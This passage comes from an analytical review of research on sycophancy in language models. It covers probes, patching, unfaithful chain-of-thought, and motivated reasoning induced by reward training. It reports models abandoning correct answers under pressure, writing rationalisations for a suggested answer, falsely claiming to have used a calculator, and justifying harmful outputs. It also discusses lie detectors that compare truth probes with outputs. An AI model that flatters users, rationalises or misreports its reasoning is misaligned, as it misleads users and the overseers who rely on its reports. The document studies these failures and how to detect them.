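In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested whether preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), causes this kind of error. They used 400 humanities questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 in the neutral run. In most pressured runs, three other language models argued for the same wrong answer. Their arguments appeared in a user's message, as Llama's own earlier replies, or as the output of a software tool.

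The table shows the yield, the share of questions on which Llama's internal activity moved to the wrong answer.

| Source of the wrong answer | Persuasive arguments | Deliberately weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 98.0% | 99.75% |
| Llama's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 93.0% |
| User's message, unnamed sources said to agree | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| User's message, named models said to agree | 75.75% | 30.25% |
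| User's message, unnamed sources, no mention of agreement | 35.75% | 10.25% |
| User insisting alone | 44.0% | not applicable |

Kumarappan and Mujoo calculated the yield from activity at layer 25, not from written answers. They counted a question if that activity was closer to the average for the wrong answer's letter than to the average for the correct one. Activity that favoured neither letter would count about half the time, so a yield near 45% is hard to interpret, unlike one near 100%.

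A desire to please the user explains these results poorly. The user who insisted alone was aggressive and claimed to have no patience for incorrect answers, but had less effect than a single unattributed sentence stating that the correct answer was X, which produced a yield of 64%. The model also seemed sensitive to whether a claim was plausible. After three unnamed perspectives, a line saying that "3 out of 3 sources" agreed gave a yield of 82%, but "100 out of 100 sources" gave 65%. When one of the three named models argued for the correct answer instead, the yield fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. We might expect a model to treat evidence this way, although a sensible judge would not have been swayed by nearly nonsensical arguments from a tool.

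Patching located the change in the middle of the network. Pressure from the three named models lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.764. Copying activity from the neutral run into the pressured run, at the position just before the answer, had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but restored 0.289 at layer 14 and 0.668 at layer 16. From layer 18 onwards it closed about 96% of the gap, which is expected because a patch that late carries the neutral run's answer with it.

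The results for layers 14 to 16 are more informative. Chen and colleagues found that patches before layer 17 in the same model work by removing the outside opinion, because there is no answer yet to copy. If the same is true here, this result also fits the pattern in which the truth is not retrieved. The effect in these layers came from attention, with no measurable contribution from the MLP blocks, as we would expect if the model were bringing in information from the arguments.

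### What a below-chance probe shows

Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained probes on neutral runs to identify the letter of the correct answer, then applied them to pressured runs. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. At the last layer, the probe was right 18.75% of the time when three named models argued in the user's message, and 1.5% when the arguments appeared as Llama's own replies.

A probe that had lost the information should do about as well as guessing. If it does much worse, it must be picking up something that points to the wrong answer, such as a signal that tracks the answer Llama gives. A probe trained on neutral runs may have learned that signal. Its low accuracy would then show only that Llama's answer had changed, and would leave open whether Llama still represented the correct answer as true.

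The yields support this explanation. If the probe only reads the upcoming answer, its accuracy should be about 100% minus the yield. In eight of the twelve main conditions, its accuracy is within 2.5 points of this prediction. For instance, when weak arguments were presented as Llama's own replies, the yield was 93% and the probe was right 5.5% of the time. Both measures derive from answer letters in neutral runs, so they provide little separate evidence about belief.

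Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, draw a bolder conclusion from a similar result. They gave models medical questions with a wrong hint from a physician and examined the questions where the model's answer changed. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of their probes fell from above 90% to about 5%, and they conclude that the model had erased the correct answer. But a probe that detects the answer the model is about to give is bound to fail on questions chosen because that answer changed. Their more flexible, non-linear probe has the same problem.

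Kumarappan and Mujoo offer another reason to doubt that a special mechanism produces agreement. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity at layer 19 into features, and found that the pressure weakened many features active in neutral runs. On 50 questions, they reset the 100 most-changed features to their neutral values, which cut the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 points. Resetting only weakened features cut it by 15.6 points, and resetting only strengthened ones cut it by 2.3. They conclude that pressure suppresses ordinary reasoning rather than switching on a sycophancy circuit.

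This is only modest evidence against a dedicated mechanism for pleasing people, because layer 19 comes after the layers where the answer changed, and such a mechanism might already have acted by then. The weakened features also seem to contain little information about the correct answer. Resetting all 100 raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 points, and most of the remaining shift in probability went to the other two wrong answers.

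### Models that nobody trained to please

Developers do not reward base models for winning approval, so if preference training supplies the motive, base models should agree less than the assistants built from them. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested the base and assistant versions of four models. The table gives each version's yield, base first, on the questions that version could answer in the neutral run.

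| Model | User's message, named models | User's message, unnamed sources | Model's own earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76%, 76% | 91%, 81% | 100%, 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 58%, 87% | 74%, 57% | 96%, 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57%, 15% | 50%, 25% | 57%, 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5%, 8% | 8%, 11% | 92%, 43% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the base and preference-trained versions on only the questions that both could answer. The base model yielded at least as much in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Mistral. Preference training therefore can't be necessary for this kind of error, and they argue that it partly protects against the error.

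This weakens the case for a motive but doesn't rule one out. An assistant might agree partly because it inherited the tendency from its base model and partly because training rewarded agreement, even if other parts of its training made it more resistant overall. The comparisons also omit the condition closest to ordinary sycophancy, in which the user alone insists.

The yield may also hide what training changed. Yao and colleagues found that training a model as an assistant made its typical lead about two to twenty times larger, depending on the model and the questions. An assistant can therefore change its answer less often than its base model even if a claim pushes both equally hard. Kumarappan and Mujoo required both versions to give the correct answer a probability above 0.8, but answers at 0.81 and 0.9999 would both pass, and the second is far harder to overturn.

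### How training could amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result about when preference training increases agreement. They analyse an idealised version in which training seeks high reward while staying close to the base model. If the base model gives reply y with probability P(y), the trained model gives it with probability proportional to

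P(y) × e^(βr(y))

where r(y) is the reward for the reply and β is how strongly training pursues it. Divide the possible replies to a user's false claim into those that agree and those that correct it. The trained model's odds of agreeing are then the base model's odds multiplied by k, the average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies divided by its average over correcting ones.

If k is 3, training raises a base model's rate of agreement from 20% to about 43%, or from 1% to about 3%. A base model that never agrees still never agrees after training. If k is below 1, training reduces agreement. Training strengthens or weakens a tendency the base model already has, depending on the reward.

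This is compatible with the base-model results. If rewards favoured corrections in the situations Kumarappan and Mujoo tested, that would produce the fall they saw in Gemma. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured agreement on a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts, so the opposite can happen too. They trace the bias to the preferences of the people who compare replies.

On this picture, only the added agreement comes from the suspected motive. In the example where agreement rises from 20% to 43%, just under half of the final agreement was there before anyone rewarded it. We couldn't tell from a single answer of "Sydney" whether it belonged to the original agreement or the added agreement.

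### Giving way after an objection

The case for a motive is stronger when the user objects to an answer the model has already given. Yao and colleagues objected to models' correct answers without giving any argument or evidence. The three base models they could test usually kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they held most firmly. Every assistant changed its answers more often than its base model did. Even on the firmest fifth of their answers, the assistants changed them between 6% and 52% of the time.

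Models seem to start giving way to users before preference training. Developers usually first train an assistant to imitate example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu-3 family, giving way was most common after this stage and became less common after preference training. In OLMo-2, it increased at both stages. A model could learn from the example conversations that assistants apologise and change their answers when users object. It would then still be continuing text, but imitating different examples. Smaller base models may also behave differently. Yao and colleagues cite a finding by Genadi and colleagues that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave way about half the time.

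When the user's reply named a wrong answer, the assistants adopted it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim came before the question. Mistral's assistant switched to the user's answer on nearly all the questions it had answered most firmly, where its original answer typically led the next-best option by at least 14 in log-odds, or more than a million to one. A rational listener would switch only if the user's "I think the answer is B" were stronger evidence than that.

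Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because an update on evidence should depend on how firmly the model held its own answer. Their argument seems right for most of the assistants. Qwen's was an exception, adopting the user's answer only about a quarter of the time when it held its own most firmly. But compliance could be a habit with no motive behind it. The base version of Llama-3.1 also adopted the user's answer about half of the time, however firmly it held its own, so this pattern isn't a sign of preference training.

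### Who is speaking

If models were simply learning from testimony, they should agree more with experts. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference, but that models agreed more with "I believe" than with "They believe". Agreement may therefore depend on whether the belief is the user's own rather than on who is likely to be right, though these results don't establish that.

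Joswin and colleagues found that a speaker's stated expertise strongly affected whether models agreed with a wrong answer. Their prompts attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and agreement rose with rank in all three models. When the physician suggested the answer, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The size of the drop is unclear because they give a baseline of roughly 60% but also describe the questions as ones the models got right without a suggested answer, though this doesn't affect the order of the ranks.

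Joswin and colleagues point out that they put the hint after the question, while Wang and colleagues put it before. That can't fully explain why the results differ, because Yao and colleagues also put their claims first and still found that credibility mattered. It may be more important that Wang and colleagues varied what users claimed about themselves, while the physician in Joswin and colleagues' study was a third person whose rank the prompt stated as fact. A model might reasonably discount people's descriptions of their own expertise.

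Even that discount isn't universal. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that yielding rose by about 16 points with each step as the user went from uncertain to confident to expert to authoritative. This scale mixes confidence with expertise, so it can't show which one the model responded to.

The advantage of "I believe" is also weaker evidence of a motive than it seems, because something similar appears in base models, which had no training in pleasing users. In the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama-3.1, a user's plain opinion had a push 0.75 larger than a professor's. The difference was 0.5 in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model that Yao and colleagues tested, but as the Qwen base models grew, the advantage shifted to the professor, whose push was 0.5 larger in the largest model. In the assistants made from these models, the advantage went from 0.25 in the user's favour in the smallest to 1.8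 in the professor's favour in the largest. Qwen's assistant training therefore seems to have shifted weight towards the expert, which we would not expect from training to please the user.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared a user who claims to be an expert with an unnamed "verified source", each naming the same wrong answer. On 512 test questions, three open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters preferred the source's wrong answer 69% to 75% of the time and the user's 25% to 52% of the time. If a model mainly wanted the user's approval, we would expect it to follow the user more often than the source.

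Agreement with users may still have a separate cause. Kumar and Chopra found one direction in each model's activity for following the source and another for following the user. Removing the user direction from Qwen3.5 reduced agreement with the user by 42 points but agreement with the source by only 11. The separation was less clean in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. We would expect a separate user direction if the model had a motive to please users, but also if it treated users and documents as different kinds of evidence.

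### Results that would show a motive

To separate a motive from deference, an experiment has to change what the user wants without changing what anyone claims to know. Gur and Sackeim did something similar when they had students succeed or fail before hearing the voices.

| Test | If the model only defers | If it has a motive to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The user hopes the answer is B but gives no opinion | B gains about as much as from a bare mention | B gains more |
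| A professor says B and the user hopes the professor is wrong | The model moves towards B | The model moves less towards B, or away from it |
| Developers train two copies of one base model, rewarding agreement in one and accuracy in the other | Both respond in the same way to the user's hopes | The copy rewarded for agreement responds more to them |

Yao and colleagues included the sentence "For reasons of my own, I'm really hoping the answer is B" in their tests, but none of the ten comparisons their argument rests on uses it. A comparison that did would need the base model as a control, because people often write that they hope for things that turn out to be true, and a text predictor could learn that pattern.

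The last test is meant to distinguish a motive from a habit. If rewarding agreement made a model agree equally with everyone, including the professor the user hoped was wrong, the model would have learned a general readiness to accept claims. If the model instead agreed more with claims the user hoped were true, it would be reasonable to say that its answers depended on what the user wanted. That would be something like the motive Mele's account requires, but it would not show that the model also intended to deceive itself.

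## Reasoning traces that argue towards the suggested answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. These traces allow a different test of the deflationary account, which explains self-deception as biased treatment of evidence. A trace might show a model dismissing the parliament in Canberra and emphasizing Sydney's size, whereas the answer "Sydney" alone doesn't show how it treated the evidence. Don, the rejected author, showed a similar bias when he decided that his referees had missed a subtle point.

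A trace may also justify an answer the model had already reached. The model computes each word from the text before it, including the trace, so the trace can affect the answer, but the model may not rely on it much. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of unfaithful traces in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They compared models' answers to prompts with and without a cue favouring a particular option. Models gave reasons for the favoured answer without mentioning the cue that had influenced them.

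Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used the same design with three small models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets covering exam subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and algebra (AQuA). For each question, they hinted at every option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer that the model appeared to have given already, or a label hidden in the prompt's formatting. They sorted the responses into three main groups:

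- Motivated: the model switches from its neutral answer to the hinted one.
- Resistant: the model keeps its neutral answer despite the hint.
- Aligned: the hint matches the answer the model gives anyway.

"Motivated" here means only that the model changed its answer to match the hint, which is not evidence that it had a motive. Some of these changes corrected a wrong answer, so not all of them were sycophantic.

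*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace isn't unfaithful just because it leaves out the hint, since any short account of a computation spread over many parallel parts has to omit something. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that training probably teaches models to write down intermediate results they will need later, such as a converted number, and a hint isn't one of those.

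Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time but a helpful one less than 2% of the time. If models left out hints to conceal bad reasons for their answers, we would expect them to acknowledge harmful hints less often than helpful ones.

### What a probe can detect before the reasoning starts

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on the models' activity just before the first word of the reasoning and just after the last. They excluded traces that mentioned an expert or formatting hint. The early probes distinguished runs that would end in a switch from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82.

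They also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small model that read each complete trace and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. The comparison used only motivated and aligned runs, since a resistant run is obvious from its answer. The early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and the late probes did better, by a clear margin in Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one in Llama.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on many labelled examples of the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano was given only written instructions. A classifier trained on as many labelled traces might extract as much information from them as the probes do from the internal activity.

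Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model may commit to the hinted answer early and then write a justification for it. But the early probe's score could also come from detecting how hard the question is. Suppose that half of the questions are hard, and that each question has four options, each hinted once. On a hard question, the model follows all three hints that differ from its own answer, and on an easy one it follows one of the three. Three quarters of the switches would then come from hard questions, and three quarters of the other responses from easy ones. A probe that detected only difficulty would score 0.75, well within the reported range. To rule this out, researchers could compare the hints that a model followed with those it resisted on the same question.

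Another of their probes identified the option named in the hint. When Qwen was given an expert's hint on MMLU, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell towards the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin think the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer. But the probes could also identify the hinted option at the end of the trace when the model had rejected it. So the probe results show that the model has taken in the hint, but not that it plans to reach the hinted answer. The hint may still have mattered in the middle of the reasoning, because attention heads can retrieve it from the prompt at any point.

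Even if a model does commit to an answer early, this might have little to do with pleasing anyone. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report evidence from probes and steering that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. If they do this on ordinary questions, doing it after a hint isn't evidence of a motive.

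### The sentence that changes the answer

*Sycophantic Anchors* looks for the change inside the trace. The researchers gave four reasoning models science questions at the end of a conversation in which the user had shared a worry or a personal story. The user then suggested a wrong answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model got right in more than half of ten neutral attempts. This check is fairly lenient, so some wrong answers could still be ordinary mistakes.

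When a model wrote its reasoning, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence and had the model complete it 20 times from there. If a(k) is the share of correct answers when the model continues after sentence k, the importance of that sentence is

a(k − 1) − a(k)

A sycophantic anchor is a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5. For example, a sentence would qualify if including it lowered the share of correct answers from 80% to 30%.

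In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then asked which geological events are most common along the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model's first four sentences favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, and the odds for that answer reached about 220 to 1. In the fifth, the model cited the destruction of the village and said it was "leaning towards tidal waves and sedimentation", and the odds moved to about 11 to 1 in favour of the user's answer. They returned to about even when the model conceded in the next sentence that earthquakes and volcanoes were "definitely related", but it still chose the user's answer.

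This looks like the biased treatment of evidence that deflationists describe, because a fact about the user's family has little bearing on which events are most common. The model had already favoured the correct answer, so it hadn't failed to retrieve it. That answer was then either replaced or outweighed, and there is no sign in the trace that the model used it to decide what to avoid.

It's harder to say how typical this example is. In the Llama model, the researchers counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors and had Claude Opus 4.5 sort them into six types. Claude labelled 41% as false rationalisation and 22% as open deference to the user. But all six types describe failures, so Claude could not label a sentence harmless. One example of false rationalisation is the statement that bacteria live everywhere, including in hot springs, which is roughly true.

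The number of anchors is also suspiciously high. Only 101 of the traces were sycophantic, so there were about 14 anchors for each sycophantic trace, and an average trace had only about 20 sentences. Fourteen anchors would lower the share of correct answers by at least 7 in total. Since that share must stay between 0 and 1, other sentences in the same trace would have to raise it by at least 6. Across all 509 traces, only 360 sentences raised it by 0.5 or more. Some anchors occurred in traces that ended correctly, but many of the labels are probably noise from the small number of completions.

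The table shows how well each model's activity predicted its sycophancy. The first two columns give a probe's accuracy at the end of the prompt and at the end of the anchor. The third gives R², the share of the variation in the model's preference between the correct answer and the user's answer that is explained by its activity. The last two compare a probe with a classifier given only the words of the trace, using a looser definition of an anchor (an importance of 0.2).

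| Model | End of prompt | End of anchor | R² | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 0.74 | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Falcon, 7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 0.58 | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 0.54 | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 0.48 | 75.2% | 72.3% |

*Sycophantic Anchors* concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. Both this result and that of Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes are compatible with a weak lean at the start that grows as the model writes. The two results seem to conflict, but their scores use different scales. If a probe's readings for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 corresponds to an accuracy of about 61% to 74%, which overlaps with the 55% to 68% in the first column.

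Llama was the only model in which the probe clearly detected something that the words didn't reveal. In Falcon, the words alone did better than the probe by 8.7 points. Falcon combines attention with a different kind of layer, and the researchers suggest that the signal is in those layers, where their probes couldn't read it. The Falcon results are hard to rely on, because one version of the paper reports 79.3% accuracy at layer 34 in a table but chance accuracy there in the discussion.

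### Working backwards from the user's number

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computation behind a biased argument by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the model with an approximation built from interpretable features, then maps how those features influence one another. They tested the map by suppressing features in the original model.

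The problem required the model to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly. According to the map, it did the following:

1. It took the 4 from the user's message and the 5 from the problem.
2. It divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8.
3. It wrote 0.8 where the cosine should go.
4. It multiplied 0.8 by 5 and arrived at the user's 4.

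The trace reads as a calculation that runs forwards from the cosine to the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's output moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number.

Fitting the steps to a target in this way doesn't require the true result. If the user suggests t and the remaining step is to multiply by 5, the model needs an intermediate value of

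x = t / 5

This formula doesn't use the true cosine, which is about 0.755 (taking 23423 in radians) and would make the product about 3.8. If the user had suggested 3, the same procedure would have given 0.6.

Truth-guided avoidance would also require the model to represent the true product, or at least to represent that the user's number was wrong. If the user's number happened to be right, a model that was fitting its steps to the target would still work towards it, while one that was avoiding the truth would steer away from it.

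Some fabrication depends on knowing the truth. An accountant who falsifies a company's books may need the real figures to keep the false ones close enough to be plausible. A model might do the same with a calculation it could perform, but here it had no correct value for the cosine to work from.

For the same reason, this isn't a sycophantic answer in the strict sense, since the model couldn't have answered correctly without the user's influence. Given the same cosine without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and apparently guessed. On a companion problem involving the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, it did the real calculation and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. So in this pair of problems, the model worked backwards from the suggested answer only when it didn't know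 the correct one. We would expect the opposite if it needed to know the truth in order to evade it.

Two problems in one model can't establish a general rule. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are the successes. They also could not explain why the model attended to the user's number. If the model had a motive to agree, that motive would probably have influenced this step.

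### Rewarding one conclusion and asking for another

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) gave copies of Llama 3 8B something like a motive through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests, and others for recommending safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed ones. They then gave each copy a list of principles that required the opposite of what it had learned.

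Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also rated more of their reasoning as aimed at a predetermined conclusion. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that angry readers would bring about social change. Another took an immediate payoff despite instructions to favour long-term benefit, and played down the delayed one by saying "I may not even need it in a year".

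The most useful result comes from training two copies of a model with opposite rewards, one to prefer safe options and the other to prefer risky ones. Each copy produced reasons to ignore principles that supported the opposite preference. Because both started from the same model, the direction of the bias must have come from the reward.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the main tests of choices about risk and delay, the instructions told the model to say which answer it thought was right before considering the principles, which encourages justification after the fact. Without this step the models obeyed more often, but in most settings obedience still declined with training. The judge could also see when the reasoning was heading for a forbidden conclusion, and may have rated it as biased simply because it was disobedient. One of the researchers independently rated 50 traces on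 a five-point scale and was within one point of the judge on 46 of them, but could also see where the reasoning was heading. Each experiment ran only once.

This experiment is probably the closest match to Mele's account among the evidence from traces, because training gives the model a preferred conclusion and the model then weighs reasons in a way that favours it. But a preference for an immediate payoff isn't true or false, so the experiment shows biased weighing of reasons, not that the bias produces a false belief. It also can't show whether the reward created a motive or only a habit of reaching one conclusion.

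### Whether the model accepts its own argument

Howe and Carroll distinguish biased reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A trace can faithfully record a biased process, and they note that a model "could sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning". Such a trace can also persuade another model that reads it. The quoted description would fit a self-deceiver better than a model that gave no weight to the argument it wrote, but Howe and Carroll didn't test what their models believed.

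Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written argument by changing the argument and checking whether the answer changes. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* summarises earlier experiments in which, on many tasks, the answers stayed the same after researchers corrupted the reasoning. Some GPT models still solved arithmetic word problems after a researcher altered a number in one of the steps. In those cases, the written argument can't have been the only basis for the answer.

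Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, did a similar experiment with sycophantic answers from models that reason about images. They selected questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried. They replaced the model's reasoning with its own correct reasoning from the neutral run, left the user's claim in place, and asked only for the final answer. They could do this with three models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Grok-4.2-Reasoning.

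On mathematics problems with figures, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers became correct. Gemini and Grok recovered in nearly every case, and GPT-5.4-Mini in half. The answer therefore seems to depend on the reasoning before it, so the models were probably also relying on their sycophantic arguments when they gave the suggested answers. However, correct reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, so the models may have partly copied that answer.

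On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, the same change corrected only 31.4% of the answers. Even when given their own correct reasoning, the models usually agreed with the user. Their sycophantic arguments on these questions may therefore have contributed little to their answers. Islam and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much derivation a question requires.

The reverse experiment would test more directly whether the model accepts its own argument. Researchers could keep the sycophantic argument but delete the user's claim, then let the model finish. If it still gave the wrong answer, the argument would be enough to produce that answer without pressure from the user. If it returned to the correct answer, the model probably didn't accept the argument and had written it to fit the user's claim.

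Some traces are already evidence against acceptance. In the long arguments that Tang and colleagues staged, the models' reasoning often still contained the correct position when they gave in. The tsunami trace is less clear, because the model's concession about earthquakes may show only a suspicion, which Mele's fifth condition allows.

So models probably do build on their own biased arguments when the answer takes several steps to derive, which is acceptance in a limited sense. Mele's sixth condition also requires the self-deceiver to wrongly regard the reasoning as properly directed. To test for this, researchers would need to measure how the model represents a false step while using it. The Hypocrisy Gap's score for the pressured run is meant to measure something similar, but over a whole explanation. In the cosine problem, a truth probe might not flag 0.8 as false, since the model had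 no better value to compare it with. The model might still represent that it got the number by dividing 4 by 5, in which case it would hardly have deceived itself about its reasoning.

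## What each pattern implies for detecting self-deception

A lie detector for a language model compares a truth signal with the model's output. If the model writes that Sydney is Australia's capital while a probe marks that claim as false, the detector flags the answer. This works only if the model still represents the truth where the detector takes its reading, so some of the four patterns are much easier to detect than others.

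### What a lie detector would find

When a model never retrieves the truth, it has no internal representation that contradicts "Sydney" when it chooses that answer. A lie detector would classify the answer as sincere, which would be right in the sense that the model isn't representing one thing and saying another. To catch such answers, a developer would have to look instead for the influence of the user's opinion, for example in the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found, which carry that opinion to the position where the model picks its answer.

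When a model works out the truth and then loses it, detection depends on which layers the detector uses. A probe on the last layers would find nothing wrong with the answer, while one on the middle layers might detect "Canberra" before it disappeared. But a mismatch between the middle layers and the final answer isn't always a sign of self-deception. A model might lean towards Sydney at first, because it is the better-known city, and then correct itself. A detector that flagged every mismatch would flag these corrections too.

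When the model still represents the truth internally but the user's remark has more influence on its answer, a developer can detect the self-deception from a single run. The probe marks "Sydney is the capital" as false while the model is writing it, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer or which part of the conversation misled the model. The probe must track truth, however, because one that tracked the model's answer would agree with whatever the model wrote and never detect the conflict.

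Truth-guided avoidance would produce the same mismatch and the same flag, but it may require a different fix, because strengthening the truth signal could make the model agree more. It would be sensible to ablate the signal in a sample of flagged runs before deciding what to change.

A lie detector is least useful for Mele's kind of self-deception, because the true belief typically never forms. It should do better with Davidson's kind, but it would also flag a model that was simply lying to the user.

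Shkolnikov proposes testing for lying by checking whether a model favours a falsehood because misleading someone brings an advantage. In a simulated stock-trading task, falsely denying an insider trade protects the model's gains, while falsely admitting to one gains it nothing. A model that favours only the useful falsehood is probably responding to the benefit of deceiving. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that what the recipient knew could affect how strongly a model preferred a deceptive answer.

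A developer could adapt this test to the Canberra example by telling the model that the user has an atlas open. A lying model has less reason to say "Sydney" to someone who can check, while a model that has accepted the answer has no such reason to change it. A changed answer wouldn't prove that the model had been lying, though, since mentioning an atlas might also make it think harder about geography.

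Shkolnikov cites an argument by Cooney, Africa and Irving that lie detectors must be tested on models that demonstrably hold information contrary to what they say. Such tests are right for measuring how well a detector catches lies, but they could overstate how well it catches sycophancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 95% of demonstrated lies and flags 10% of sincere answers. If the model still holds the truth in only 40% of sycophantic answers, the detector will flag 44% of them (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 10%).

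### Comparing two runs of the same question

If the truth is missing from the pressured run, a developer can look for it in the neutral run. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) built 8,234 matched items for this kind of comparison. They studied three open mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks and sends each token to only a few of them.

Each item has a pressured version, which they call the nudge, and a neutral version. There are two possible answers, and the user favours one of them. Just before the model answers, they measure its preference for the user's option:

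s = score of the option the user favours − score of the other option

The belief push is the difference that the opinion makes:

Δ = s(pressured) − s(neutral)

The table applies this to Australia's capital, with Sydney and Canberra as the options and invented scores.

| User favours | Neutral s | Pressured s | Δ | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | −3 | 1 | 4 | Canberra, then Sydney |
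| Sydney | −6 | −2 | 4 | Canberra both times |
| Sydney | 1 | 5 | 4 | Sydney both times |
| Canberra | 3 | 7 | 4 | Canberra both times |

The push is 4 in every row, but only the first row contains a sycophantic answer. In the second the model keeps its correct answer, in the third it was wrong from the start, and in the fourth the user is right. To detect a sycophantic answer, a developer has to check whether s changes sign as well as how far it moves. Somebody also has to know which answer is true, because s would change sign in the same way if a model wrongly favoured Sydney and a user persuaded it to answer Canberra.

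Comparing a model's answers with and without the user's remark doesn't depend on a truth signal, so it can catch a sycophantic answer whichever pattern produced it. It can't identify the pattern, but it needs only the answers, so it also works on models whose internal activity is private. Random sampling can make single answers differ even when the remark has no effect. If a model answers "Canberra" 90% of the time with or without the remark, two single answers will differ in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Comparing scores or repeating each run many times avoids this problem.

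When the user only asks "Are you sure?", the model's first answer can serve as the neutral run. A neutral run is harder to make in a long conversation, where the user's opinion may be spread over many messages and deleting it may also delete facts the model needs. Telling the model to ignore the opinion does not work as well as removing it. When Hassani and colleagues instructed their models to be objective, the push toward the user's opinion grew by 8% to 29%.

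They also looked for the influence of the user's opinion inside the models. They wrote four versions of each item, with the opinion either absent (neutral) or present (pressured) and an answer already filled in that either agreed or disagreed with the user. They compared the model's activity with and without the opinion while keeping the answer the same, then averaged the differences to get a direction that marks the opinion's presence. Comparing agreeing answers with disagreeing ones might have given a direction that marks the answer itself.

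Swapping activity between the paired runs in both directions showed that the push depends on a small set of components in the later half of each model, including 8 to 13 attention heads. Some of these heads attend to the words of the opinion and carry its effect, so they may have much the same function as the opinion heads.

A developer could use such a direction to detect the influence of a user's opinion in a single run. But it would register the opinion whether or not the user was right, and whether or not the model gave in. Whether the model gives in also depends on how strongly it favored its original answer, which the neutral run measures most directly. A detector built on stated opinions might also miss content-free pushback, which relied on largely different attention heads in the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

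Another option is to leave the user's remark in the prompt and ablate the direction, which approximates a neutral run. A version of this removed 60% to 87% of the push. It also lowered the models' MMLU scores to between 80% and 86% of their usual level, so some answers would change because the ablation had damaged the model. Rewriting the prompt is probably better when possible.

These results come from two-option questions, with measurements taken only at the position just before the answer. Hassani and colleagues also measured movement towards the user's belief without checking whether that belief was false, so their percentages don't measure how many sycophantic answers a developer would catch.

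### When the same bias is in every run

Comparing runs can only reveal an influence that differs between them. Suppose the model's preference for an answer is the sum of what its information supports (t), a bias it has in every conversation (b) and the effect of the user's remark (u). The comparison gives

(t + b + u) − (t + b) = u

and the constant bias disappears.

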